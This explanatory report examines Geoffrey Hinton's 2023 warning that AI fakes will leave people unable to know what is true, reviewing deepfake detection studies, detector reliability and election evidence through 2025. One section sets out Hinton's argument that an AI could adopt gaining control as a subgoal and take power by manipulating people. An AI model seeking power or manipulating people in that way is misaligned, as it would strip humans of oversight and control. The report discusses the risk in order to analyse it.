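# Geoffrey Hinton's 2023 warning that people will "not be able to know what is true anymore"

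## What did Hinton say, and how did it fit with his fear of AI taking control?

Geoffrey Hinton is a British-born computer scientist who spent his career on neural networks, mathematical systems that learn skills by analysing data. He took up the idea in 1972 as a graduate student in Edinburgh, when few researchers believed in it. In 2012, at the University of Toronto, he and two of his students built a network that learned to identify common objects in photos, and Google paid $44 million for the company the three had started. Hinton then worked at Google part-time for about ten years. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's closest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. In spring 2023, aged 75, he resigned from Google to speak about the dangers of the technology he had helped create.

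One of those dangers was a flood of fakes. Generative AI, which produces new text, images, sound or video on request, had made fakes easy to make. A deepfake is a realistic image, recording or video, made or altered with AI, of something that did not happen. Misinformation is a wider term for false or misleading content, whether or not the person spreading it means to deceive. Hinton talked most about existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or permanently takes control from people.

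By spring 2023, AI tools were already good enough to cause trouble. In March, OpenAI had announced GPT-4, the model behind the newest version of ChatGPT. CNN reported that in early tests and a company demonstration, people used it to draft lawsuits, pass standardised exams and build a working website from a hand-drawn sketch. Fake images of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket had spread online. On the day the news of Hinton's resignation broke, Prakash (2023), in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*, pointed out that the Republican National Committee had just published AI visuals of a future under a re-elected Joe Biden, with China invading Taiwan and banks failing. Voice-cloning programs could imitate a particular speaker from a short recording, though video generated from a written description still looked crude. Fakes already existed, so Hinton was predicting how many there would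 be and what they would do to people.

### The sentence in the New York Times

Cade Metz, a New York Times reporter, interviewed Hinton in Toronto in late April 2023, and his article, *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ Leaves Google*, came out on 1 May. Its one sentence about fakes describes Hinton's "immediate concern", which is that fake pictures, video and writing will flood the internet and that the average person will "not be able to know what is true anymore".

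Only the words "not be able to know what is true anymore" are in quotation marks in the article. The rest is Metz's paraphrase, including "immediate", "the average person" and "will". The quoted words have no subject or date, and a reader cannot tell whether Hinton said this will happen or only that it might.

The sentence also runs together three claims that can come apart:

- Fakes will become abundant.
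- People will fail to tell a fake from a real item.
- People will lose the ability to know what is true.

Metz's sentence moves from a flood of fakes to the loss of truth without mentioning the step between them, the failure to tell fake from real. The internet could fill up with fakes that most people spot at a glance. People could also be very bad at judging a photo by eye and still find out what happened by checking who published it or waiting for a second report.

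Other outlets changed the sentence when they repeated it. CNN wrote that Hinton feared a world where "many" will be unable to know what is true. *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023), from the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle (DW), used "people" and filled in the missing step by describing fake images and texts that appear genuine. Prakash kept "the average person" but changed the "immediate concern" to "one of his main concerns", which replaced a claim about timing with one about importance. These small edits affect what would count as the warning coming true. "Many" could be a minority, whereas "the average person" sets a definite standard, and testing forensic experts would not show whether it had been met.

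Deutsche Welle also wrongly reported that Hinton told the Times that advances in AI posed "profound risks to society and humanity". The phrase comes from a March 2023 open letter, published by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, that called on laboratories to stop training the most powerful AI systems for at least six months. Metz attributes the phrase to the letter and says that Hinton did not sign it. Hinton said a week later that he had found the request "completely unrealistic" because AI was too useful in medicine and elsewhere for anyone to stop developing it.

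Hinton objected to the Times article on the day it appeared because he thought Metz had implied that he left Google in order to criticise it. In tweets quoted by the fact-checking site Truth or Fiction, he said he had left "so that I could talk about the dangers of AI" without having to consider the effect on Google, which he said had "acted very responsibly". He then wrote "Maybe I over-reacted" and said he was only correcting a nuance. In the quoted tweets, he did not object to the sentence on fakes.

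Hinton's broadcast interviews over the following days suggest that Metz had the substance right. On 5 May he spoke to PBS NewsHour, an American television news programme, and the transcript by Bennett and Cuevas has him describing the risk of "a lot of fake news, so nobody knows what's true anymore". On 9 May he told another programme, Amanpour and Company, that AI might make it "impossible to know what's true by having so many fakes out there" (PBS, *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the “Existential Threat” of AI*, 2023). If anything, the spoken versions are stronger than the printed one, since "nobody" includes more people than "the average person". Like the printed one, they attribute the problem to the number of fakes without arguing that people will be unable to recognise them.

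### The risk he wanted to talk about

In both interviews Hinton mentions fakes as one item in a list and quickly moves on. On NewsHour he named fake news first, then polarisation, as companies get people to click on things that make them indignant, and then unemployment, with the gains going to the rich. He continued, "And then there's the risk that I want to talk about," which was superintelligent AI, meaning AI much more intelligent than people, taking control. He explained that plenty of other people were covering the rest. Four days later he called the fakes "a different danger". When his interviewer, Hari Sreenivasan, stayed on fake news, Hinton answered a question about it and then said, "But that's not the main thing I'm talking about."

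The Times article puts fakes first and uses the word "immediate" for them because it lists Hinton's worries in order of time. Misinformation is already possible, the job market changes "in time", and the threat to humanity lies "down the road". "Immediate" therefore means soonest rather than most serious, and readers who thought fakes were Hinton's main reason for leaving Google misread his priorities.

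In a 2021 commencement address quoted by CNN, Hinton had already distinguished immediate dangers from distant ones. He called lethal autonomous weapons "much more immediate and much more terrifying" than robots taking over, which he then thought was "a very long way off". In 2023 he told Metz that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did.

He gave his reasons for the change on Amanpour and Company. A Google chatbot called PaLM could explain why jokes were funny, which had long been his private test of understanding. ChatGPT held thousands of times more common-sense knowledge than any person, with only about a trillion connection strengths to the brain's 100 trillion, so he suspected it had the better way of learning. Copies of one model can also train on different data and then share what they learned by copying connection strengths. He estimated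 that this transfers trillions of bits a second, compared with hundreds when people talk to each other.

Hinton's argument that a more intelligent AI could take control depends on what he calls subgoals. Suppose someone gives an AI system a goal and lets it set intermediate goals of its own, much as a person who wants to reach the airport first decides to find a taxi. Getting more control is an intermediate goal that helps with nearly every other goal. So a system with a reasonable assignment could end up seeking power as a means to it, and a system much smarter than people could get that power by persuasion. Hinton compared humans to a two-year-old whose parent asks whether he wants peas or cauliflower, and who does not realise that he could refuse both.

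Both of Hinton's warnings therefore involve persuasion. People use AI fakes to deceive others, while in a takeover the AI system itself would manipulate people. In May 2023, fakes were already circulating, but many experts, including many of Hinton's students and colleagues, told the Times that the threat to humanity was hypothetical.

Hinton still described the other threats, including fakes, as "also severe". He compared fake videos to counterfeit money and wanted similar criminal penalties for them. There is also reason to treat his warning about fakes as the firmer of the two forecasts. He told Sreenivasan that predicting the future is like looking into fog, where the first hundred yards are clear and then there is a wall. He put the wall at about five years, and the danger from fakes, which he described as immediate, falls within that period.

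### Why he expected cooperation on takeover and not on fakes

Hinton had a tactical reason for putting AI takeover first. He thought it was the one AI danger on which rival countries could work together, because nobody wants to lose control to a machine.

 

He argued that the Chinese, the Americans and the Europeans would all be worse off, so their interests align as they did over global nuclear war, which the two sides of the Cold War cooperated to prevent. He had used the same reasoning at a technology conference two days after the Times article. According to Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, he said there, "We're all in the same boat with respect to the existential threat".

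Politicians do not share an interest in stopping fakes, because a fake that hurts one politician helps another. Hinton imagined governments agreeing that fake videos manipulate voters so effectively that every one must carry a label, but he said, "The problem is that some politicians would like to lose democracy." He believed that fake news had already served somebody's purposes in the Brexit referendum and the 2016 American election. He said it was harder to see where collaboration would come from on any threat other than AI takeover.

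The half of this about fakes seems sound as far as it goes. The half about takeover is weaker, because Hinton's own remarks count against it. He told Metz that global regulation might be impossible because, unlike with nuclear weapons, nobody can know whether a company or country is working on the technology in secret. At the conference he said that competition between Google and Microsoft, and between the United States and China, made further development inevitable. Countries can all fear the same outcome and still race towards it if each is more afraid of coming second. A shared interest gives them a reason to sign an agreement but no way to check that the others are keeping it.

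He has kept trying anyway. In October 2026 he and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him, joined about 400 scientists in signing an open letter on AI models capable of hacking. Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, reports that the signatories want a global organisation to write rules for containing such models and log containment failures.

### The complaint that takeover is a distraction

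Geoff Bennett, who interviewed Hinton for NewsHour, told him that other AI experts had objected that talk of a dystopian future draws attention away from harms AI is doing now, such as misinformation, fraud and discrimination. Hinton replied that he did not want to distract from those harms, which he called "very important concerns" that people should be working on too. He wanted to add the existential threat to the list, partly because of the prospects for international collaboration.

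The following month, Hinton responded to a sharper version of the complaint at Collision, a technology conference in Toronto. Hemmadi (2023) notes in *Existential risk of AI is ‘not just science fiction’* that AI experts had criticised him for overshadowing warnings about bias and discrimination against marginalised people. He accepted that bias was a current problem but called it "relatively easy to fix compared to all the other things". He said developers can analyse a biased system and correct it, and need only aim for one that is significantly less biased than whatever it replaces.

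Neither reply fully answers the objection. The critics were concerned that attention is limited, and saying that both problems matter does not settle which one gets more of it. Hinton's appearance on Amanpour and Company, where he turned the conversation from fakes back to superintelligence, is a fair example of their complaint. His answer on bias does not apply to fakes, since he never suggested that fakes would be easy to fix. In his favour, he was open about focusing on control and leaving present harms to the people already covering them. He also wanted far more money for both kinds of problem. By his rough estimate, 99 percent of spending went into developing AI and 1 percent into its dangers. He thought the split should be closer to half and half, with the safety half covering bad side effects as well as control.

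### Fakes in his later lists

Hinton gave the fullest of his early lists of AI's harms in his Collision talk in June 2023. CTV News counted six: bias and discrimination, battle robots, joblessness, echo chambers, existential risk and fake news. He again compared fake news to counterfeit money, but now said he was unsure whether it could be dealt with in the same way. In October, on the American programme 60 Minutes, he talked about a whole class of people losing their work and about battlefield robots. According to Fortune (2023), he concluded that he could see no path that guaranteed safety.

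Hinton returned to Collision in June 2024, five months before the American presidential election. Web Summit's *Governments should force AI firms to run ‘lots of safety experiments’* (2024) lists the threats he named as autonomous weapons, bioterrorism, cybercrime, surveillance by authoritarian regimes and fake videos corrupting elections, alongside the existential threat. He raised the fake videos almost as an afterthought, calling them "one of the dangers we didn't talk about in detail". He predicted a lot of them that year and suggested advertisements that would teach the public to expect them. His worry about fakes had also narrowed since May 2023, from whether people could know what is true at all, with elections as one example, to elections alone. According to Web Summit's paraphrase, he now considered surveillance the most urgent danger.

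When Hinton won the Nobel Prize in October 2024, Fortune (2024) described him as a man whose own discovery had become "a source of ceaseless concern". The following summer, he complained that the industry's leaders do not usually think about the long-term consequences of what they build (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame*).

By autumn 2026 Hinton was giving interviews every few weeks, and takeover dominated the coverage. Ten days after he addressed a briefing for American senators, Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, again reported his warning that AI systems might derive subgoals that lead them to want to get rid of people. In a podcast interview of 6 October he called for something like the approval process for new drugs, with developers having to show that a frontier model is safe before releasing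 it. He thought there might be only a year or two left to prepare. Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese account of that 55-minute conversation, summarizes it in five points: regulation, the shrinking time available, jobs, education and his own use of GPT for research. In November, TechRadar's *‘It might be that we would have been better off’* reported that he was worried about attacks on financial systems and power supplies, and about a gap between rich and poor that could tear society apart.

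Hinton's estimates of the risk in these interviews are hard to reconcile. Constantin reports that he has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity in the coming decades at 10% to 20%. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had dismissed that figure as unscientific. Hinton answered that he was pointing to a serious risk, not making a specific prediction, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. Five days after Constantin's article, *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI* (Alpañés, 2026) quoted him in its headline as saying "I think there's a 1% chance it will destroy us". The headline gives no period or condition for the 1%, so it cannot be compared directly with a figure for the coming decades and is weak evidence that he changed his mind. A month later, Kennedy (2026) asked him in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* whether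 AI might really exterminate mankind, and he said there was "a significant chance of that". Given his answer to Huang, Hinton probably doesn't intend his figures to be precise.

None of these 2026 headlines mentions fakes, and neither do Huxiu's five points. This is weak evidence about what Hinton believes, because interviewers choose the questions and editors choose the headlines, and he may well still hold the view he expressed in 2023. It is better evidence about his public message. The danger the Times called his immediate concern is no longer the one he is known for warning about.

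## Can people tell AI-made photos, voices, videos and text from real ones?

Researchers have run dozens of experiments on whether people can recognise fakes. Hinton also predicted a flood of fake content, but the evidence on its size is much rougher.

### How much of what people see is fake?

In October 2026, CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* reported Hany Farid's estimate that half of the content widely viewed on the internet is fake. Farid studied manipulated images for years at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-founded GetReal, a digital forensics company.

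The estimate is best read as an expert's guess, because CBS's one-sentence summary of it gives no sample, platform or definition. "Fake" might mean only AI-generated, or it might also include staged clips and old footage with a false caption. "Widely viewed" matters too, because a few very popular fakes can account for a large share of views but a tiny share of uploads. A forensic examiner also sees an unusual selection of material, since people tend to send him things they already doubt.

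A proper measurement would need a random sample of posts from a named platform, weighted by views, and a reliable way to tell whether each one was AI-made. The second requirement is the difficult one, because a detector that wrongly flags 10% of genuine posts would make a feed with no fakes look 10% fake.

Growth figures avoid some of this trouble, but they don't show how common deepfakes are. *Scientists Think This Is the Best Way to Detect AI Slop Imagery* (Yildirim, 2026) cites growth of roughly 900% a year in the number of deepfakes online from 2023 to 2025. That is about a hundredfold increase over two years, but the share can still be small if it started very small. Loreben Tuquero, who covers AI for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, told Capital News Service, a student newsroom at the University of Maryland, that AI was not the main source of misinformation in 2024. She said most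 misinformation was text-based claims, and AI content generally did not yet look real enough. She thought the danger had grown by 2026.

Hinton was right that fakes would multiply. None of these figures shows what share of an ordinary person's feed is fake, though that share matters a great deal.

### What a detection score means

In a typical experiment, people sort a mixture of real and AI-made items. Detection accuracy is the share they sort correctly. If half the items are fake, guessing scores about 50%, and so does calling everything fake. If researchers counted only the fakes, calling everything fake would score 100%.

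Researchers therefore separate skill from a general lean towards one answer. They start from two rates: H, the share of fakes a person flags as fake, and F, the share of real items the person wrongly flags. Then

- skill: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- lean: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so that z(50%) is zero. A person who flags real and fake items at the same rate has a d′ of zero, however often they cry fake. A positive c means a lean towards "real".

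Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share?*, used these measures on 973 American adults in November 2025. Participants each watched 18 silent clips of everyday scenes, half of them made with Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney, and classified 62.5% correctly. They labelled 61.5% of the AI clips and about 37% of the real ones as AI-made, which gives a d′ of roughly 0.64, indicating some skill at telling them apart, and a c close to zero, indicating almost no bias toward either answer.

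People's accounts of whether they tend to guess "AI" or "real" can be misleading. In an image test, *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), 70% of one group and 89% of another said they would choose "AI" when they could not decide. Yet both groups recognised about 80% of the real images and only 58% and 40%, respectively, of the AI ones, so they answered "real" more often than "AI".

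People may also do better or worse at spotting fakes in a feed than in a laboratory. Study participants know that some of the items are fake and are trying to find them, which could raise their scores. *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026) tracked the eyes of 40 people who either watched clips normally or looked for fakes, and found that gaze patterns did not differ between real and AI-generated videos. This gives little reason to expect fakes to catch the eye of a viewer who isn't looking for them. But laboratory clips usually come without sound, a caption or an account name, any of which could give a fake away, so their absence could lower scores. It's not obvious which effect is larger.

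### Photos

In April 2023, the month Metz interviewed Hinton, *Seeing is not always believing* reported that participants correctly classified 61.3% of a mixture of AI images and internet photos. They recognised about 67% of the real photos and 56% of the AI images. The following year, Diel and colleagues' meta-analysis of 56 papers on various kinds of deepfakes found that human performance was near chance.

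People did better in a much larger image quiz, correctly identifying 76% of AI images and 74% of real photographs, according to *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025). The quiz had 50,444 participants, according to *What you see is not what you get anymore*, and its AI images came from generators such as Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Adobe Firefly. Accuracy on individual AI images ranged from 32% to 99%, so the average depends heavily on which images researchers choose.

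For *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) deliberately chose images that were hard to classify. His 165 users averaged 54% accuracy in telling real photographs from Midjourney pictures, and they improved little with repeated attempts. This result supports the title's claim for hard images but is weaker evidence about the pictures people usually see.

Das's *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time* compares old image generators with new ones, which makes it the most useful source for judging Hinton's forecast. American adults identify images from early Midjourney models about 71% of the time, but images from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time.

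In one large recent experiment, however, people could usually identify portraits from new AI generators. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, tested 1,664 people on real portraits and ones made by ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3, and found an average accuracy of 85.2%. Two-thirds of the image pool was AI-made, so someone who always answered "AI" would have scored about 67% if the images each person saw had the same mix, which is still well below the participants' average. Participants who said they looked for odd texture or a painting-like appearance did better, which suggests that these generators had a recognisable style in mid-2025. Developers can change that style, so I don't expect accuracy to stay this high.

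### Video

Three experiments, including Xue and colleagues' study, used generators from 2025 and 2026. In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025) showed 36 silent clips to 87 people with no professional background in AI or video. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) tested an estimated 118 people, mostly students at technical universities, on five-second silent clips of one person speaking to a camera, an audience or an interviewer.

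| Study | Generators | AI clips caught | Real clips recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xue and colleagues | Sora 2, Veo 3, Midjourney | 61.5% | 63.5% |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | Veo 3, LTX Video, Wan VACE | about 57% | 64% |
| Shykula and colleagues | Veo 3.1, Kling 3.0, Grok Imagine 1.0, Wan 2.6, Wan 2.2, HunyuanVideo 1.5, LTX 2.3 | 52.6% | 76.0% |

Viewers in Sarfraz and colleagues' study spotted 79% of the clips that LTX Video had animated from a still image, but only 43% of those that Veo 3 had produced from a written description. Each method had only six clips, so a couple of unusually good or bad ones could have moved these figures. The researchers also conclude that viewers were biased towards assuming a clip was synthetic, but their own averages don't support this, since viewers answered "AI" slightly less than half the time. The exception was real nature footage, which viewers misjudged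 about half the time.

Viewers in Shykula and colleagues' study told fake clips from real ones better than the paper's subtitle, "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore", suggests. They flagged 52.6% of the fakes but only 24% of the real clips. Shykula and colleagues describe 52.6% as barely above chance, but viewers with no skill who flagged 24% of the real clips would also have flagged about 24% of the fakes. The viewers' d′ was around 0.77, slightly better than in Xue and colleagues' experiment.

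People struggle to tell some generators' videos from real ones. When LTX 2.3 animated the first frame of a real video, viewers identified 25.2% of the results as fake, almost exactly the rate at which they mistook genuine footage for fake. They caught 47.5% of Veo 3.1's clips and 76.5% of Grok Imagine's. The same participants caught 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes in two collections made largely with older techniques. Since the people and the task were the same, the rates for LTX 2.3 and Veo 3.1 were probably lower because their fakes were better.

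Asking more people to judge a video helps only up to a point. *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* collected ten judgments on each of 96 videos. Combining them made the verdicts more consistent, but did not catch the manipulations that most workers had missed.

### Voices and text

Barrington, Cooper and Farid found that listeners thought a cloned voice and the real one belonged to the same person about 80% of the time, as Sarfraz and colleagues report. This result measures how alike the voices sound, which is slightly different from whether listeners can tell that one is artificial. A listener could agree that a clone sounds exactly like her brother and still notice something artificial about it. But likeness may be enough for a fraudster on the telephone, because the person answering has no reason to check whether the voice is real.

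Readers can't check text for visual clues such as hands or shadows. Frank and colleagues (2024) tested people in several countries on images, audio and text, and participants often performed at or below chance, according to the summary in *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026). They tended to rate AI-made items as more likely to be human work. Today's language models are much better than those of 2024, so there is little reason to think readers now do better. There is less evidence on text than on pictures, though text was one of the three things Hinton named.

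### Why suspicion alone is a poor guide

Suppose a viewer judges both real and fake items correctly 60% of the time, which is close to the video results. If 50 out of 1,000 items are fake, the viewer flags 30 of the fakes but also 380 of the 950 real items. Only about 7% of the 410 flagged items are fake.

The cause is the base rate, the share of all the items a person meets that are fake. Writing it as b, the share of flagged items that are fake is

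bH / [bH + (1 − b)F]

If 5% of the 1,000 items are fake, the viewer's flag raises the chance that an item is fake only to 7%, which is hardly worth acting on. If half are fake, the same viewer, with the same accuracy, flags 300 fakes and 200 real items, so 60% of the flagged items are fake.

Even a more skilled person, who judged 85% of both fake and real items correctly (roughly the average in Kim and Kim), would flag about 43 fakes and 143 real items in the first feed. More than three-quarters of the items they flagged would be real.

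This is why it matters that we lack a figure for how common fakes are. If Farid's estimate of one half held for someone's feed, their suspicions would be right more often than not. In a feed where 5% of items are fake, a person who distrusts whatever looks odd would reject far more real items than fake ones. The share of fakes also varies within a feed, so a sensational clip from an unknown account deserves more doubt than a friend's holiday photo, even if the two look equally convincing.

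### Training, confidence and age

Training can help people recognise AI-generated images. Macdonald (2026), in *Six features can help you spot AI-generated faces*, reports that researchers at the Australian National University nearly doubled participants' accuracy at spotting such faces by teaching them to look at six features. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) describes gains among professionals, who were tested on one set of images before training and another set afterwards.

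In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, seeing a few examples raised people's accuracy on AI images from 42% to 56% and on real ones from 78% to 82%. Because accuracy rose on both, people seem to have become more skilled, not just more suspicious. The improvement may not last, since Kim and Kim caution that the clues that exposed older generators may not work on newer ones. For example, Tuquero's tip that AI videos generally run for about eight seconds will stop working once longer ones are common.

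Surveys seem to conflict on how confident Americans are that they can recognise AI-made content. Verasight's *AI-generated video detection inspires confidence in seven-in-ten Americans* reports that 71% of 1,000 American adults had at least some confidence in recognising AI videos in November 2025. Two months earlier, the Pew Research Center found that more than half of Americans were not confident they could detect AI-generated content. Much of the gap may come from the wording, since Verasight's 71% includes 26% who were only "somewhat" confident. Without them, the figure is 45%.

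Participants in Xue and colleagues' study expected to get 62% right on average and got 62.5%. These averages were close because overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. The weakest quarter expected 59% and scored 45%, while the strongest quarter expected 64% and scored 82%. Kim and Kim found a clearer link between confidence and accuracy, perhaps because they asked about confidence after the test, when people had some idea of how they had done.

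Older people did worse in both studies. Among Kim and Kim's phone users, accuracy fell by about 0.6 percentage points per year of age, or 24 points between the ages of 25 and 65. Among computer users, it fell by about 9 points over the same age range. Xue and colleagues found that older adults did not rate their own ability correspondingly lower, which leaves them more exposed to deception than the average adult.

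### Automatic detectors

Much of the software for detecting fakes has become less reliable. Shykula and colleagues tested nine published detectors, all trained on a 2019 collection of manipulated faces. Each detector's score was the chance that it would rate a random fake as more suspicious than a random real clip, so guessing would score 50%. The detectors scored between 76% and 94% on a 2025 collection of face swaps and talking faces, but between 44% and 70% on the new clips. The detector that did best on the first test fell from 94% to 50%.

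Newer training data fixed part of the problem. When the researchers retrained the best detector on clips from the generator HunyuanVideo 1.5, its score on Veo 3.1 rose from 77% to 96%, but its score on Kling 3.0 fell from 71% to 70%. Training on clips from LTX 2.3 lowered its average score across all generators. Developers can therefore keep a detector useful by updating it, but they cannot easily predict which new fakes it will miss.

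Detectors also pick up traces that people can't see. Three of the nine scored around 80% on the LTX 2.3 clips that viewers could not distinguish from real footage. Commercial tools may do better than these research models, though Matthew Wright, who leads a detection project at the Rochester Institute of Technology, told Capital News Service that the best of them were "so-so". Detectors also face the same base-rate problem as human viewers. When real posts greatly outnumber fakes, even a low false-alarm rate can produce many false accusations.

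Farid has become more pessimistic about whether people or software can detect deepfakes. Iowa Public Radio's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (July 2026) reported that he said deepfakes had become good enough to evade tools he created, and that he no longer trusted his own eyes. The report's summary gives no failure rate, so it is unclear whether his tools now miss a few fakes or most of them. His remark about the tools is consistent with what Shykula and colleagues measured in detectors that had not been retrained.

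### Checking where an item came from

Nearly all these experiments remove the information a careful person would want most. A participant in the DF26 test saw five silent seconds of somebody at a podium. At home, they could look for the full speech, check whether the speaker's office had published it, or wait for a newspaper to confirm it. Wright advises distrusting raw video from an unfamiliar source and putting more trust in video from a reliable news organisation. In the example above, this would replace the base rate of fakes across the whole internet with the rate for one publisher, which can be far lower.

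Checking the source is less useful when the only source has a stake in what people believe. In February 2026, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit an Iranian elementary school and killed more than 150 people, CBS News reports. President Trump at first suggested that the missile might have belonged to another country. Iran released a video as evidence that the missile was American, and viewers who knew the video came from Iran still had to decide whether to believe it.

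## Have AI fakes changed what people believe, how they vote or whom they trust?

Settling Hinton's strongest claim, that people would lose the ability to know what is true, requires evidence on beliefs, votes and trust, not just experiments on spotting fakes. In 2023 Hinton thought some of that evidence already existed. He told PBS it was "fairly clear" that organisations like Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had affected the Brexit vote "by pumping out fake news". He also thought it "very clear" that somebody had manipulated Facebook to affect the 2016 American election.

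### Brexit and the 2016 election

Hinton was probably wrong about Cambridge Analytica and Brexit. Elizabeth Denham, then the UK Information Commissioner, spent three years investigating how campaigns used personal data, and her staff reviewed 42 laptops and computers, 31 servers and over 300,000 documents. She concluded in her office's final letter to Parliament (ICO, 2020) that the company took no part in the referendum campaign beyond early enquiries about data from UKIP, an anti-EU party. The company did limited work for the campaign group Leave.EU, analysing UKIP's membership data. The Facebook data it bought covered registered voters in the United States, so it could not have used that data in the referendum.

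Denham enforced data-protection law, so she could establish who held which data, but she did not measure whether anyone changed their vote. Several senior figures refused to be interviewed. Byline Times (2020) complained that the press had read too much into a letter of limited scope, and that informed critics had never accused Cambridge Analytica of working with the Leave campaigns. But Hinton did name the company, so Denham's finding counts against his example, although it does not settle whether false stories from other sources changed votes.

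Denham suspected that the company or its partners had used the Facebook data in the 2016 US campaign, but she could not determine which data went into which advertisements. She found mostly standard, freely available software, and staff who privately doubted that their predictions were accurate. She described targeted advertising, which can be entirely truthful.

The evidence on votes is better for the 2016 election. For *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (2023), Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users several times between April and the November election. They matched the answers to the posts in each person's feed, including those from Russian accounts posing as Americans. One percent of users accounted for 70% of exposures to the Russian accounts. Strong Republicans, who were likely to favour Trump already,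 saw about nine times as many of these posts as Democrats or independents. In the last month of the campaign, the average user's feed contained about 4 posts a day from the Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

Eady and colleagues then compared each person's preference in April with their eventual vote. Exposure was associated with a change of −0.18 percentage points in voting for Trump, with a 90% interval from −1.15 to 0.78. They found no meaningful link between exposure and people's positions on issues or how polarised they thought the candidates were.

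This makes a large effect through Twitter unlikely. But the study was observational, so it cannot establish cause, and it did not cover hacked emails or Facebook, the platform Hinton named. Facebook estimated that Russian content could have reached 126 million of its users over two years. Eady and colleagues also warn that a foreign campaign can do damage through the domestic reaction when people discover it. Hinton's claim about 2016 is therefore unproven, though he called it "very clear".

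### The argument that more fakes would change little

Five months after the Times article, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) quoted Hinton's phrase in *Misinformation reloaded* as an example of an overblown fear. They divide the fear into concerns about the quantity, quality and personalisation of misinformation.

On quantity, they argue that demand limits how much misinformation people consume. False stories were already easy to produce and find, and many went unnoticed. More of them would matter only if people wanted more than they could get, and the heavy consumers already had plenty. Those consumers tend to be strong partisans or to distrust institutions. Attention is also limited, so new fakes mostly compete with old ones.

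On the quality of fakes, Simon and colleagues argue that Photoshop had let people make convincing false pictures for decades, but fact-checkers struggled more with crude edits and real pictures taken out of context. They add that most people get their news from a few mainstream outlets and would rarely see the improved fakes. AI could also make reliable news more appealing. They calculate that, because misleading content is so much rarer, its appeal would have to grow 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news to tip the balance.

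AI makes it cheaper to tailor a message but not to deliver it to the right person. Earlier studies found that tailored political messages had small effects at best.

Cheap, realistic video has weakened the argument about quality more than the others. Photoshop took skill and produced a still picture, whereas a tool such as Veo 3 turns a typed sentence into a moving scene with sound. The claim that most people see little misinformation also needs new data, because the evidence for it predates such video. That claim is more plausible when people look for news than when an app picks the next clip. Someone who only wants to be entertained can still come away believing that a fake event happened.

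The point about limited attention still holds. Simon and colleagues also credit journalists and fact-checkers with keeping misinformation rare in wealthy democracies, and concede that the effects might be worse elsewhere. But newsrooms can be fooled too. In October 2026 OpenAI reported stopping an Iranian operation that had used ChatGPT to write almost 100 fake news stories under the names of seven invented reporters. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that some were convincing enough for legitimate outlets to publish. Readers who checked the publisher of those stories would have been reassured.

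### Elections before 2026

Two days before Slovakia's September 2023 parliamentary election, an audio clip spread in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of a liberal party, seemed to be talking to a journalist about rigging the vote. Šimečka and the journalist both said it was fake, but it appeared during the silence required by law before polling day, which made it harder to rebut. Šimečka's party lost to Robert Fico's, which had led most polls for months. The clip became a standard example of a deepfake that swung an election, but Fico's lead in the polls is enough to explain his party's victory.

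In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received phone calls in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. Nobody knows how many people stayed home because of the call. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reported that the man who made the audio said it took him 20 minutes and cost $1. The consultant who hired him faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges.

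In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined every case in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in elections around the world in 2024. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. One candidate with laryngitis, for example, openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters. They estimated that making something similar to each of the 39 deceptive fakes without AI, such as by hiring a voice actor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. They also cited a News Literacy Project count in which "cheap fakes", made by ordinary editing or mislabelling, were seven times as common as AI fakes in misinformation about the American election.

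The review is good evidence that deceivers did not need AI in 2024. It is weaker evidence of how many fakes there were, because the database may have missed many, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge. Their cost comparison also works best for a single fake. A campaign that wants one clip can easily afford a few hundred dollars, but that is several hundred times the price of the New Hampshire audio, and the difference matters to anyone who wants a thousand clips.

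Other assessments of 2024 agree that AI had little effect on results. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, found 27 viral pieces of AI content in that year's European elections, and the people who saw them mostly agreed with them already, according to VICE's *Did AI Deepfakes Change the 2024 US Election*. Such content can still do harm. Schiff, who studies political deepfakes, told PolitiFact that these deepfakes had stirred up partisan hostility "seemingly quite effectively".

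In October 2025, days before Ireland's presidential election, a fake news bulletin showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. A voter who believed it would have had no reason to support her. She won with 63% of the valid vote, so the fake might have lost her some votes, but it did not persuade most of those who voted.

### The 2026 midterms

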